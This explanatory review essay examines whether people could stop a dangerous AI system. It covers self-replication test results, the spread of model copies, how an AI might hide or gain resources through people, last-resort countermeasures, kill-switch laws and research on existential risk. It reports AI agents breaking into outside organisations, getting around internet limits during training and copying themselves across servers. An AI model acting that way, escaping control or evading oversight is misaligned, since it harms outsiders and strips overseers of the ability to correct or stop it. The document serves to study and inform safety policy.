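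To run at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of its graphics processors. A high-end graphics card for a home computer has 24 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 44 such cards at 8 bits or 22 at 4 bits. In practice it needs more, because the processors also need memory for the work in progress. If each card draws 450 watts, 44 of them use about 20 kilowatts, as much as ten electric heaters. The 8-bit version takes about 23 hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits per second, while Conficker would take less than a tenth of a second.

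A model of this size could therefore not spread as Conficker did, by putting a full copy of itself on each ordinary home computer. It would need a data centre or many linked machines, which are expensive and use a noticeable amount of power. A superintelligence might need even more hardware, though nobody knows.

A smaller model with 27 billion parameters takes only 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a single home graphics card. Developers publish the weights of many models of this size, and cannot recall them afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. If that lag persists, people will be able to download an open model with similar abilities within a year of any closed model's release, although it may still need a data centre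 to run.

### What models can do in tests

To survive independently, a system would have to obtain a copy of its own weights, find computing power, install itself there and keep its access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests simplified versions of these abilities with a set of 20 tasks called RepliBench. On 11 of them, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

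Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access. The UK AI Security Institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A system with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. According to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world. The institute had also seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously.

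The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, was similarly cautious. It noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, and that they had shown the ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. In one of these, a model given the opportunity copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers.

Three months later, researchers at Palisade, whose maths test featured in the shutdown experiments, reported a test that combined the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), they instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

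| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 4 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 3 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 46 of 82 | 33% |
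| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (published weights) | Its own | 77 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (published weights) | Its own | 11 of 59 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights were on their developers' servers. They copied the larger Qwen model instead, so their results measure skill at the task and do not show that they could escape. To escape, they would have to steal their own weights and then find hardware large enough to run them. Both developers have since released more capable models.

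The Qwen models copied themselves, and some of their copies made further copies. The larger model succeeded 19% of the time on the first server, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, each measured in separate runs against different weaknesses. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave the smaller model one instruction on a machine in Canada. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without further help, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

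Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, concluded from these results that the time was near when "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Other experts told reporters that the models would be unlikely to repeat these results outside the laboratory, and one compared the test environments to "soft jelly". The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of attack.

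Air and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' point. Each target server had a single, easy flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add. It also held login details in a place where real servers rarely keep them. The instructions named the target, whereas a system outside the laboratory would have to find servers that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Air and colleagues think this search, which they did not test, is probably the main obstacle to real-world copying. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 attacked a real company, so the weakness of the laboratory targets is less reassuring than it was in May.

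### When copies multiply and when they die out

Whether a population of copies would grow depends on how often each copy tries to copy itself, how often it succeeds, and how long it lasts. The population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it.

Suppose each copy attacks one new server a day and lasts ten days. Ten days is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry figure that Air and colleagues cite. If 6% of the attacks succeed, each copy makes an average of 0.6 others and the population shrinks. If 33% succeed, each copy makes 3.3 others and the population grows quickly until suitable servers run out. If defenders then cut the average life of a copy to two days, each copy makes only 0.66 others and the population shrinks again.

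These inputs are illustrative, and the success rates come from easy targets. But the calculation shows that people can reverse a system's spread without catching every copy. They can repair vulnerable servers, which lowers the success rate, or find intrusions sooner. Both measures work against a fixed worm and would probably work against the models in Palisade's test. A more capable system might try to counter these measures by changing its methods or by spreading more slowly to avoid attention.

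In Palisade's test, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. The transfers were large enough to notice in principle, but companies that work with AI move large models between servers every day, and the agents did not always use the same method.

### Finding the machines

Once a system has spread, the defenders' options depend on where its copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a hopeful case in which the copies have reached only a few easily found data centres, and shutting these down is "relatively technically straightforward". In the pessimistic case, the copies run on many personal computers or across a network of hijacked devices, and finding them all could be effectively impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, similarly considers an emergency stop practical for a centralised system under its operator's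 control, but much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other machines and systems, according to remarks reported by NDTV.

Defenders could try to trace the copies through their internet addresses, or through hidden marks in the text they produce. To slow the spread, "Technical Requirements" also proposes that cloud providers, financial services and online job markets check that their customers are real people, and that governments publicly ask people not to cooperate with the system. The checks would have to be in place beforehand, and would be of little use against copies on stolen machines.

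Preparations are also more advanced for data centres than for scattered devices. The same paper rates the technology as ready now for inspecting data centres, tracking shipments of AI chips and imposing controls at the data centre. It gives its lowest rating, for methods with no working prototype, to monitoring or restricting consumer computers and to chips that report their own location. A government preparing for a dispersed system would therefore have to start with the least developed tools.

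Defenders may not know at first that they are dealing with an AI system. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

### Last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against a dangerous system that had already spread around the world. He assumes that the AI threatens human welfare on a large scale, so that even very destructive measures might be justified.

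Exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground would produce electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would therefore take about 150 explosions, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Nobody can know the effect without trying it.

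The pulses might do more damage to electricity grids. This could deprive the AI of power, but people also need the grids, partly to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups, the attack might hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

A second possibility is to shut down the internet, so that copies of the AI could no longer spread or coordinate. The internet has few central points of failure, and most of the companies that carry its main traffic are probably outside the United States. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is more centralised, and nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in US territory. But many networks keep their own copies of directory information, so most lookups would keep working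 for about a day after a shutdown. The AI might not need the directory, which exists mainly for people's convenience.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Disabling the busiest exchanges and cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. The shutdown would also harm industrial control, finance and public safety. It could only contain the AI, so people would still have to eradicate it, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

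The third option is to release other software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers. The hunter might also need as much independence as the rogue AI to have a chance of defeating it, and people could then lose control of the hunter too. The hunter's main advantage would be hardware, because it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI might have to rely on whatever processors it could find on scattered devices.

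Vermeer thinks this third approach is more likely to work than the other two, but calls it highly speculative. He suggests layering the measures, with software first, an internet shutdown to slow the spread, and nuclear explosions only if everything else fails. Even this combination might not be enough, and he concludes that existing tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide.

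Vermeer's study supports the means premise only for a system that is both dispersed and hard to locate. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he says would probably be better wherever defenders could identify specific targets. He also assumes an AI that can keep running without human maintainers, which no present system can do.

### Dependence on chips, power and money

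Sceptics of the means premise point out that an AI system needs processors, electricity and cooling, all of which people supply. Processors eventually fail, and only a few dozen advanced factories, which are large and fragile, can make replacements. So even if people couldn't find every copy of the system, they could stop producing the chips it needs and wait for the existing ones to fail. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more general point that an autonomous AI would need more than intelligence to threaten humanity. Their conditions include capability, access and persistence.

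Money is also a constraint. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. A thousand copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. The larger Qwen model costs $5 to $8 an hour, and a trillion-parameter model would cost even more. A system could avoid paying by stealing computing power, but the owners might notice that someone else was using their processors.

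Defenders of the premise reply that a superintelligence could obtain all these things through people. It could earn money from online work, rent servers through a front company, and hire staff who never learned who employed them. It could also persuade or threaten someone who already ran a data centre. People collectively control the world's chips and electricity, but the system could survive if enough people with the right equipment cooperated, and they might believe they were serving an ordinary customer.

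Some evidence supports parts of this reply. Models in the UK institute's tests were already better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps, and the institute found that larger models are more persuasive in political conversations. But changing someone's opinion is much easier than recruiting them to hide a data centre, and identity checks were still a reliable obstacle to most models in early 2026. Those checks might not stop a superintelligence, since human criminals get past them fairly often.

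The sceptics have a stronger argument about scale. A system that needs thousands of linked processors cannot easily hide, because people outside its control have records of its electricity use, hardware purchases and rent. If it moves to scattered home computers, it becomes harder to find but loses much of its ability, since the links between them are far slower than those inside a data centre. It might therefore have to choose between being powerful and being hidden. If so, people would have the best chance of removing it while it was using the most hardware.

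This trade-off may weaken. Air and colleagues note that small models are improving quickly, and that a system could transfer some of its abilities to a smaller one that needs less equipment. In their test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which runs on one processor, matched GPT-5.4's success rate. Nobody knows how small a superintelligence could be. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't seem to require a data centre, but this is little evidence of how soon anyone could build something comparable in silicon.

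A stored copy has no such trade-off. The 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter model fits on one ordinary disk. A disk in a drawer uses no power and sends no traceable network traffic. The copy can do nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, so people who control that hardware can keep it inactive.

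## Whether people would act in time

Nearly every way of stopping an AI system works better when people use it early. The response premise is that people would not do all three things needed in time: notice a dangerous system, agree to stop it and stop it. Events in 2026 tested whether people could do these things, though with systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

### Noticing

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

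Another incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the agent opened the files.

The effect of such a delay depends on what the system does in the meantime. A system that doubled its number of copies every week would have about 2.4 times as many after nine days and about 4,000 times as many after 12 weeks. A system that had opened some files and done nothing else would be no harder to stop after either delay.

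AI can help people watch for attacks. According to an OpenAI statement that Perez quotes, Hugging Face's security team used its own AI agents to help detect and stop the attack. But the attackers may not have been trying very hard to hide. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the attackers seemed focused mainly on how the test's automatic scorer worked. A system that tried harder to hide could take longer to find.

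The developers acted once they knew. OpenAI moved to contain the agents, and announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and, as the Press Trust of India reported, said it would pause all other training of its most capable models.

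These pauses are good evidence against the claim that competing companies never stop. But the companies were halting their own projects on their own machines, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. A company would find it harder to accept a pause of a year, or one that cut off most of its paying customers.

### Deciding

Someone who has noticed a possible danger must still decide whether it justifies stopping the system. In the simplest case, stopping is worthwhile if the probability of a disaster, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of stopping. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and stopping the system would cost $1 billion, any chance of disaster above 0.1% justifies stopping. If stopping would cost $50 billion, the chance must be above 5%, or above 10% if stopping would prevent the disaster only half the time.

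In the AFP article that NDTV carried, Papernot said that cutting off computing power will become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions build AI into more of their work, because legitimate services would stop too. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, considered dependence on AI a more concrete risk than a machine with a will of its own.

A government can still stop an AI service quickly if it is determined to. The US Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. But few customers could have come to depend on the model in three days.

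That order also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alarm is false. The government cited a method of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The two sides had not agreed on what evidence would settle the dispute.

When emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is good. Suppose a real emergency occurs on one day in 10,000, and a monitor catches every emergency but raises a false alarm on one ordinary day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days it will raise about 11 alarms, only one of them real. Officials who have ordered ten expensive stops for nothing may hesitate over the next one. Milder measures, such as slowing a system down while people investigate, would make false alarms easier to tolerate.

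Competition is another obstacle, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the reduced risk. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow down. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place, but each would have to trust that the others were slowing down too.

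Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued against slowing down, saying that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary harm. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by the company's AI agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

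Governments compete as well. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and urged American companies to stay ahead of China. A government that wants to stay ahead may think that pausing at home would help its rival, even if it accepts that AI is dangerous.

People may also fail to act because nobody thinks it is their job. Perez gives the example of a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. The danger was visible and anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button nearby, but riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later.

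With AI, it is often unclear who has the authority to intervene. Perez had two language models independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, the system was never stopped. For harms such as fraud, deepfakes and biased risk scores, there was often a practical way to intervene but no one with clear legal authority to do so. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means to intervene were more often missing.

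The 80% figure does not estimate how often people would fail to respond to a catastrophe, because a database of harms leaves out systems that people stopped before they did any damage. Perez also found that stops were more common when the system was more autonomous, which is mildly encouraging about people's chances of stopping an AI that acts on its own.

### Many chances to intervene

A common reply to such worries is that people would not have to stop a dangerous AI system at the first attempt. To cause a catastrophe, the system would have to gain access, resources and influence over a series of steps, and people could intervene at each one. Torben Swoboda and colleagues examine this "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). The argument can make catastrophe look very unlikely. If people had a 50% chance of stopping the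 system at each of ten checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about once in 1,000 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the checkpoints are independent, but a single weakness could affect them all. If there is a 20% chance that the system can hide its activities from everyone, its chance of passing every checkpoint is at least 20%, however many there are. The same problem would arise if every checkpoint relied on one faulty monitoring program, or on one government that was unwilling to act.

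At an early checkpoint, stopping an AI system is easy and causes little disruption, but there is little evidence of danger. Later there may be plenty of evidence, but by then the system may have spread or become essential to its users. People need to intervene while the evidence is good enough to persuade them and the disruption is still small enough to accept, and there may be no such period. If humans lose influence gradually, there might not be a clear checkpoint, because each step could seem reasonable on its own.

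The 2026 incidents give the argument some support. The break-ins came to light before they caused a catastrophe, and they led developers to pause training and lawmakers to propose new powers. If weaker systems keep making visible mistakes, people may be better prepared when a more dangerous one arrives. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid being stopped would have good reason not to make such mistakes, so whether people could stop it depends largely on how they use the warnings from weaker systems.

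### Proposals for a kill switch

When Perez completed his survey in October 2026, no American law written specifically for AI gave anyone the power to halt a running system. Politicians had proposed several such laws, which differed mainly in who could order a halt and how much evidence they would need.

| Measure | Who could order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
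| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a defined incident has occurred | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate) | The developer | When the developer decides | Not passed; a senator blocked a fast-track request |
| California's recommendations | State officials | When there is strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Not law |
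| Calls for a UK kill switch | Not settled | Not settled | Rejected by the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whoever oversees a high-risk system | When the overseer judges it necessary | Law, but this duty does not yet apply |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed of the American bills. Lieu, a Californian Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texan Republican. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to stay able to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

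The secretary of homeland security could order such measures only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, even if it has not yet done any such harm.

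A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they broke out of it, but the unreleased model might still fall outside the bill. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to treat each success as an emergency, but it needs a clear limit for tests that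 affect outsiders. The published draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents.

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch controlled by its developer. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, objected that such a broad requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and the Senate never voted on the bill's merits. Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

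Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a new power over private companies, and a developer may understand a fault in its own system sooner than any official. But the developer also has the most to lose from a stop. The Hungarian article *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák*, in Világgazdaság, makes this point about companies racing one another to build more powerful models.

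California has moved towards a public power to shut down AI. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown. He returned to the idea in an executive order of 18 September 2026, but only told officials to study it and report by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

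The resulting report recommends letting state officials halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it until the court did. Unlike the House bill, the proposal would let officials act before an incident, which could save time but would also lead to more false alarms. CalMatters adds that developers would have to show that they could shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents.

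Faster reporting would have done little to shorten the delay in the Medicare case, most of which came before OpenAI learned in August what its agent had done in June. The House bill's 15-day deadline would start only when the company became aware of the incident. A shorter deadline would help other people respond once a developer knew, but developers would also need better monitoring to find out sooner.

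None of the American proposals had become law by the start of December. California legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Lieu wanted the House to pass his bill before the current Congress ended in January, after which he would have to introduce it again. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted that divided government would make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Congress could also limit what states may do. The original version of one House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting and outside audits.

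The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline of Hale's (2026) report on the decision, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, suggests that a British switch would not protect Britain from superintelligences built in the United States. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a national switch, because a country can cut off services within its borders but cannot easily turn off a data centre abroad. It is a weaker objection to having a switch at all, because a country would still need one for systems on its own territory.

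The EU's AI Act already includes rules for overseeing and stopping high-risk AI systems, although they do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid trusting its output too readily, and interrupt it so that it stops "in a safe state". Another article requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses certain serious risks.

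These duties cover noticing a problem, which most kill-switch proposals neglect, as well as stopping the system. But they apply to systems for particular high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, not to every powerful general-purpose model. Perez also criticises the Act for leaving unclear who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may start again.

### Stopping a distributed system

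A law can require a company to have an off switch, but the switch may not stop every part of an AI system. An agent might run on one company's model, use another company's cloud service and act through a customer's accounts. The developer can stop the model from answering, the cloud provider can disconnect the machines, and the customer can revoke the agent's passwords. If only one of them acts, the rest of the system may keep running, perhaps with a different model.

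Thierry Poibeau, an AI expert at France's national research centre, told AFP that the idea of a single button for AI is misleading because nobody controls the technology as a whole. He accepted that people can shut down a particular system if they control the machines and services it depends on. His objection is therefore more to the word "switch" than to the aim of the bills, which apply to particular companies and systems. The House bill lists several measures short of full shutdown, including slowing a model down, removing one of its capabilities and moving essential work to an earlier version.

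A powerful switch could also be dangerous. Világgazdaság warns that hackers, hostile states or disloyal employees might try to use it. If hospitals and banks relied on the same model, an attacker with access to its switch could disrupt all of them at once. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

Perez argues that stopping a system is a legal and institutional practice as much as a technical one. His framework covers what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. He applied it to forty laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems, and none fully specifies how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or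 when operation may resume. He also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and an emergency power over the infrastructure it uses. Officials and independent evaluators would also have a legal right to the evidence they need to make a decision. These measures would help when a developer was slow to act, because a cloud provider could disconnect the agent instead. They would help less once copies were running on stolen machines or in uncooperative countries, where eradicating them would be a separate and much harder task.

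Perez also wants essential services to have fallbacks that do not depend on AI. A hospital that could still prescribe drugs and schedule operations without its AI system would suffer less if officials switched the system off. Fallbacks would therefore make a stop easier to order. In the earlier example, if they reduced the cost of a stop from $50 billion to $1 billion, officials could justify acting on a 0.1% chance of disaster instead of waiting for 5%.

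## How academic work on AI as a risk to civilisation has grown

Most of the research on the five premises is less than 20 years old. Turing, Wiener and Good had all written about controlling intelligent machines by 1965, but Burden describes most of the thinking from then until 2000 as extremely speculative. Even academics who worried about new technologies distanced themselves from such ideas. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted superhuman machines, "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

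The subject now has its own institutes and a regular place at the main computer science conferences. Published figures for the size of its literature range from 129 documents to about 45,000, depending on what is counted.

### From philosophy to computer science

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. In 2008 he and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which made its title a standard term. Neither work was mainly about AI. According to *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the 2002 paper mentioned AI only in passing.

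Early work on the risk from AI relied on thought experiments. In 2003 Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Asking for only a million paperclips does not solve the problem. The machine could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, so it might turn the planet into equipment for counting them again. Such examples illustrated how a harmless-sounding goal could go wrong, but nobody had a system capable enough to test them on.

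Much of this work came from a few small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such systems, and in 2012 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011 and CSER, at Cambridge, in 2012.

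Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Researchers have cited it more often than either of the works that introduced the field's main terms. Its timing was also good, because neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. The subject attracted money and researchers, who could now run experiments. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, an early set of tests, placed learning programs in tiny simulated worlds, where they did very badly at problems such as avoiding unwanted side effects.

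The argument changed as more people examined it. In Burden's summary, the version that led up to *Superintelligence* involved a single system that suddenly pulls far ahead of everyone and has a goal that almost inevitably leads to catastrophe. Paul Christiano objected that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, so progress in AI would probably be gradual. Eric Drexler expected many limited AI services instead of one general agent. Ben Garfinkel argued that a feature of most possible designs may not be a feature of the ones people use. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one open window, but nobody concludes from this that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open. Burden thinks the case for existential risk is still plausible despite these criticisms, partly because it does not depend on sudden progress. Social scientists also joined the field and began studying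 how governments and companies might manage the risks.

By the 2020s, general science journals were publishing work on the subject. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, and colleagues published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments and appeared in 2025 and 2026.

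### Counting the papers that name the risk

In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They sorted these by subject using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Two papers on pandemics will probably share references even if they describe the danger in different words.

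A shared reference is weaker evidence of similarity if nearly everyone cites it. Jehn and colleagues therefore divided the weight of each shared reference by the number of times documents in the collection cite it. Suppose two papers share two references, one with 100 citations and the other with four. Their link has a strength of 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26, nearly all of it from the rarer reference. Software then grouped the documents with the strongest links.

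About half the documents had too little in common with the rest to join any group, in some cases because OpenAlex had missing or faulty reference lists. The researchers looked through these by hand for important work. They also removed groups that used "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

- foundations of the field
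- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human limitations
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, doubling roughly every three years and four months. The only clear dip came in 2020, when the number of papers on pandemics rose and the number on most other topics fell or stayed the same. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to studying COVID-19.

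The 1,105 documents still include some false positives. Some describe an "existential risk" to one person or one industry, and most papers in the pandemics cluster use the phrase loosely to mean something very bad. "Global catastrophic risk" is a more reliable search term because hardly anyone outside the field uses it.

The search also misses relevant work. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it was the first man-made threat to make many people fear for humanity's survival. Researchers were studying it for decades before Bostrom's terms existed, and most of them still don't use those terms. Much technical work on AI is missing because researchers often post it on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which academic catalogues do not cover. The figures therefore track the work of a community with a shared vocabulary and are a poor measure of how much academics as a whole study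 catastrophes.

People also disagree about which papers belong to the field. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues built an earlier bibliography, described in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), by searching for a much longer list of phrases, including "human extinction" and "doomsday", and asking volunteers to judge the results. At least two people read each of 5,961 abstracts. At least one reader considered 1,722 of them relevant, but two or more agreed on only 628. Readers agreed more than average on papers about AI, which suggests that AI is one of the easier topics to recognise as part of the field.

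Bostrom once remarked that academics had published less on human extinction than on dung beetles. Shackelford and colleagues replied that the literature was already large by 2018. Both could be right, since Bostrom was comparing only papers on extinction itself, while Shackelford and colleagues also counted research on particular threats.

### What the AI papers contain

AI usually accounts for about a quarter of the documents each year, which implies a little under 40 in 2023. It also comes up in nearly all the other clusters. Papers on pandemics, for example, discuss AI as both a help and a danger to public health.

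Some documents in the AI cluster survey the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Others examine a single route, such as military use or a race in which competing teams give up safety for speed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing AI could raise the risk from other sources, for instance by increasing political tension between nuclear powers. The cluster also includes work on less extreme harms, such as faulty AI in government offices, and on whether an AI system could deserve moral consideration.

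Müller and Cannon (2022), Ćirković (2015) and Asp (2019) all criticise the case for existential risk from AI and would rather focus attention on threats such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons. Ćirković is one of the field's founders, having co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Jehn and colleagues found more disagreement among the documents that did not belong to any cluster. Ben Goertzel (2015) accepted the logic of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, but thought the two men had shown that a catastrophe was possible and then treated it as likely. Rose Hadshar (2023) reviewed the evidence that AI systems seek power and found no real examples. She concluded that people should be less confident about the risk but still concerned. A review written today would have more to discuss, because the shutdown and blackmail experiments came two years later, although they took place in artificial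 settings.

Counts of papers on existential risk from AI include papers that reject the idea as well as papers that defend it, so a rising count does not prove growing agreement that the risk is real.

### The wider field of AI safety

Far more researchers work on "AI safety" than write about existential risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find safety research among English-language articles on AI. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, with annual output rising by 312% over the period. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

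ETO's newer tables cover 2019 to 2024. They list 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall.

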